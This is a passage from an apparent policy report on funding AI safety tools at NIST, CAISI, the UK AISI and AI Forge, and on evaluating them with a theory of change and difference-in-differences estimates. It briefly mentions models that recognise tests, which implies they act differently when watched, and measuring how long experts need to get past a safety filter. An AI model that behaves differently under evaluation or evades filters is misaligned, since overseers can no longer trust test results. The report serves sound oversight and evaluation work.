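In 2025, NIST committed only about three-quarters of its new money for AI, which is evidence that a lack of money is not the only obstacle to producing more tools.

**Access to models.** AISI has far more money than CAISI, yet Anthropic did not let AISI test a new model before release. CAISI can test unreleased models on a small budget because developers cooperate. A bigger budget would help little with independent checking unless a law or contract also gave the checkers access.

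**Skilled staff.** NIST did not have enough people to fill all its AI posts in 2025. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include people who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It says it was designed like a start-up inside government. Governments can therefore recruit such people, at least under the right conditions. More money would help if Congress let CAISI use it to raise salaries, but new posts at current pay may stay vacant.

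**Computing power.** Computing power, unlike access, is mostly something a funder can buy. The UK government says the Alignment Project offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing credits of up to £5 million, which allow experiments beyond the usual reach of academics. AISI has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. AI Forge also provides computing on top of its grants. To repeat Anthropic's search of its records, an outside researcher would need the records and enough computing power for a model to review 9.2 million transcripts. If each review cost ten cents, the total would be $920,000.

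**Award delays.** AI Forge's first competition closed about a year after the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the winning teams will need up to another year to do the research. SLES made awards about half a year after its first deadline, which is quicker but still long enough for several new models to appear. Late budgets add to the delay. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its 2027 drafts six weeks after the fiscal year had begun. Small, fast grants would help researchers test current models. Delay matters less for basic research, which should remain useful after any one model is replaced.

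**Changing mandates.** CAISI's latest name change has probably done little damage, because its duties stayed almost the same. The loss of leaders and uncertainty over what it may publish are more serious. AISI reports long-term funding commitments, which should make planning easier, though it too has an interim director. In research, the clearest harm is that SLES closed after two rounds, leaving its teams to look for a new programme.

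Funding seems to be the main constraint on university research, since NSF has had to turn down good proposals for lack of money. More grants would probably produce more research on explaining models and on tests that models can't recognise. To monitor AI systems, a benefits office often needs its supplier's logs more than a new method. A shared test of guardrails needs agreement on what to count and access to real traffic, as well as money.

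### How a funder would know that a tool worked

A funder can easily find out whether a team delivered what it promised, but it is much harder to tell whether the tool made anything better. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, written for NIST, Lane (2026) proposes a way to assess this for AI standards. She finds very little earlier work on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals. Her method is well tested in fields such as medicine and development aid, but nobody has yet applied it to standards.

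The method starts with a theory of change, a written account of how the spending is supposed to lead to the result. For a tool that warns the benefits office when its agent's accuracy drops, the account might be:

1. **Inputs:** a $1 million grant, engineers and old claims.
2. **Activities:** the team builds the detector and tries it on past rule changes.
3. **Output:** working software.
4. **Outcome:** offices notice a drop in accuracy sooner and correct it.
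5. **Goal:** fewer people lose benefits by mistake.

Writing this down shows where the plan could fail. If offices don't install the software, the funder needs to know whether they had never heard of it or found it useless, because publicity would solve only the first problem. Lane makes the same point about standards that nobody adopts.

The next step is to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the tool. Suppose 20 offices install the detector and their wrong decisions fall from 60 to 40 per 1,000 claims within a year. It is tempting to credit the detector with the whole improvement. But suppliers also released better models that year, and in 20 similar offices without the detector, wrong decisions fell from 58 to 50. The better estimate of the detector's effect is

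(60 − 40) − (58 − 50) = 12 fewer wrong decisions per 1,000 claims.

This is called a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the detector. That could easily be false if offices volunteered, because well-run offices may be more likely both to volunteer and to improve anyway. Lane raises the same problem for voluntary standards, where participating companies may differ from the rest. The funder could largely avoid the problem by choosing at random which offices get the detector first.

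Evaluators also need to choose the measure carefully, since a count of successful appeals would miss claimants who gave up. A result from disability claims may not hold for tax refunds. Evaluators should also look for harm. Governments can use technical standards to keep out foreign products, as Lane notes, and a detector's false alarms can waste caseworkers' time.

Each tool needs its own outcome:

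| Tool | Easy to count | Better evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Benchmarks published | Buyers who used the scores chose systems that made fewer mistakes at work |
| Testing | Tests run | Predictions made before release matched the system's record a year later |
| Monitoring | Offices with the software | Those offices found faults sooner than similar offices without it |
| Limiting | Requests blocked | Attacks took more skill and time, and honest users lost little |
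| Explaining | Papers and diagrams | Repairs based on the explanation removed the fault more often |
| Independent checking | Audits completed | Auditors found serious faults the developer had not disclosed, and someone fixed them |

Federal programmes mostly plan to count the items in the middle column. NIST's target for CAISI is a set number of evaluation reports, and AI Forge teams finish by demonstrating their results to a council.

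For very rare disasters, the method can't measure the final goal. If the chance that AI helps cause an epidemic is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten years without such an epidemic is almost no evidence that a filter works. The funder has to measure an earlier step instead, such as how long experts need to get past the filter, and accept that the connection between that measure and actual attacks is unproven.

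Evaluation also costs money. Randomised trials can be extremely expensive, while studies of existing records are often cheap. Lane cites a task force that recommended spending $5 million a year on outside evaluation of a national AI research resource, about 1.2 per cent of its proposed six-year budget of $2.6 billion. The same percentage of a $15 million round of AI Forge grants would be roughly $170,000, which might pay for an analysis of records that offices already keep, but probably not for a large trial.

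Lane recommends starting with a feasibility study to choose a suitable design. In the detector example, the study has to happen before any office installs the software, because the estimate depends on how many wrong decisions each group made beforehand. A funder could make this a condition of the award and hold back part of the money until the offices had collected the figures.
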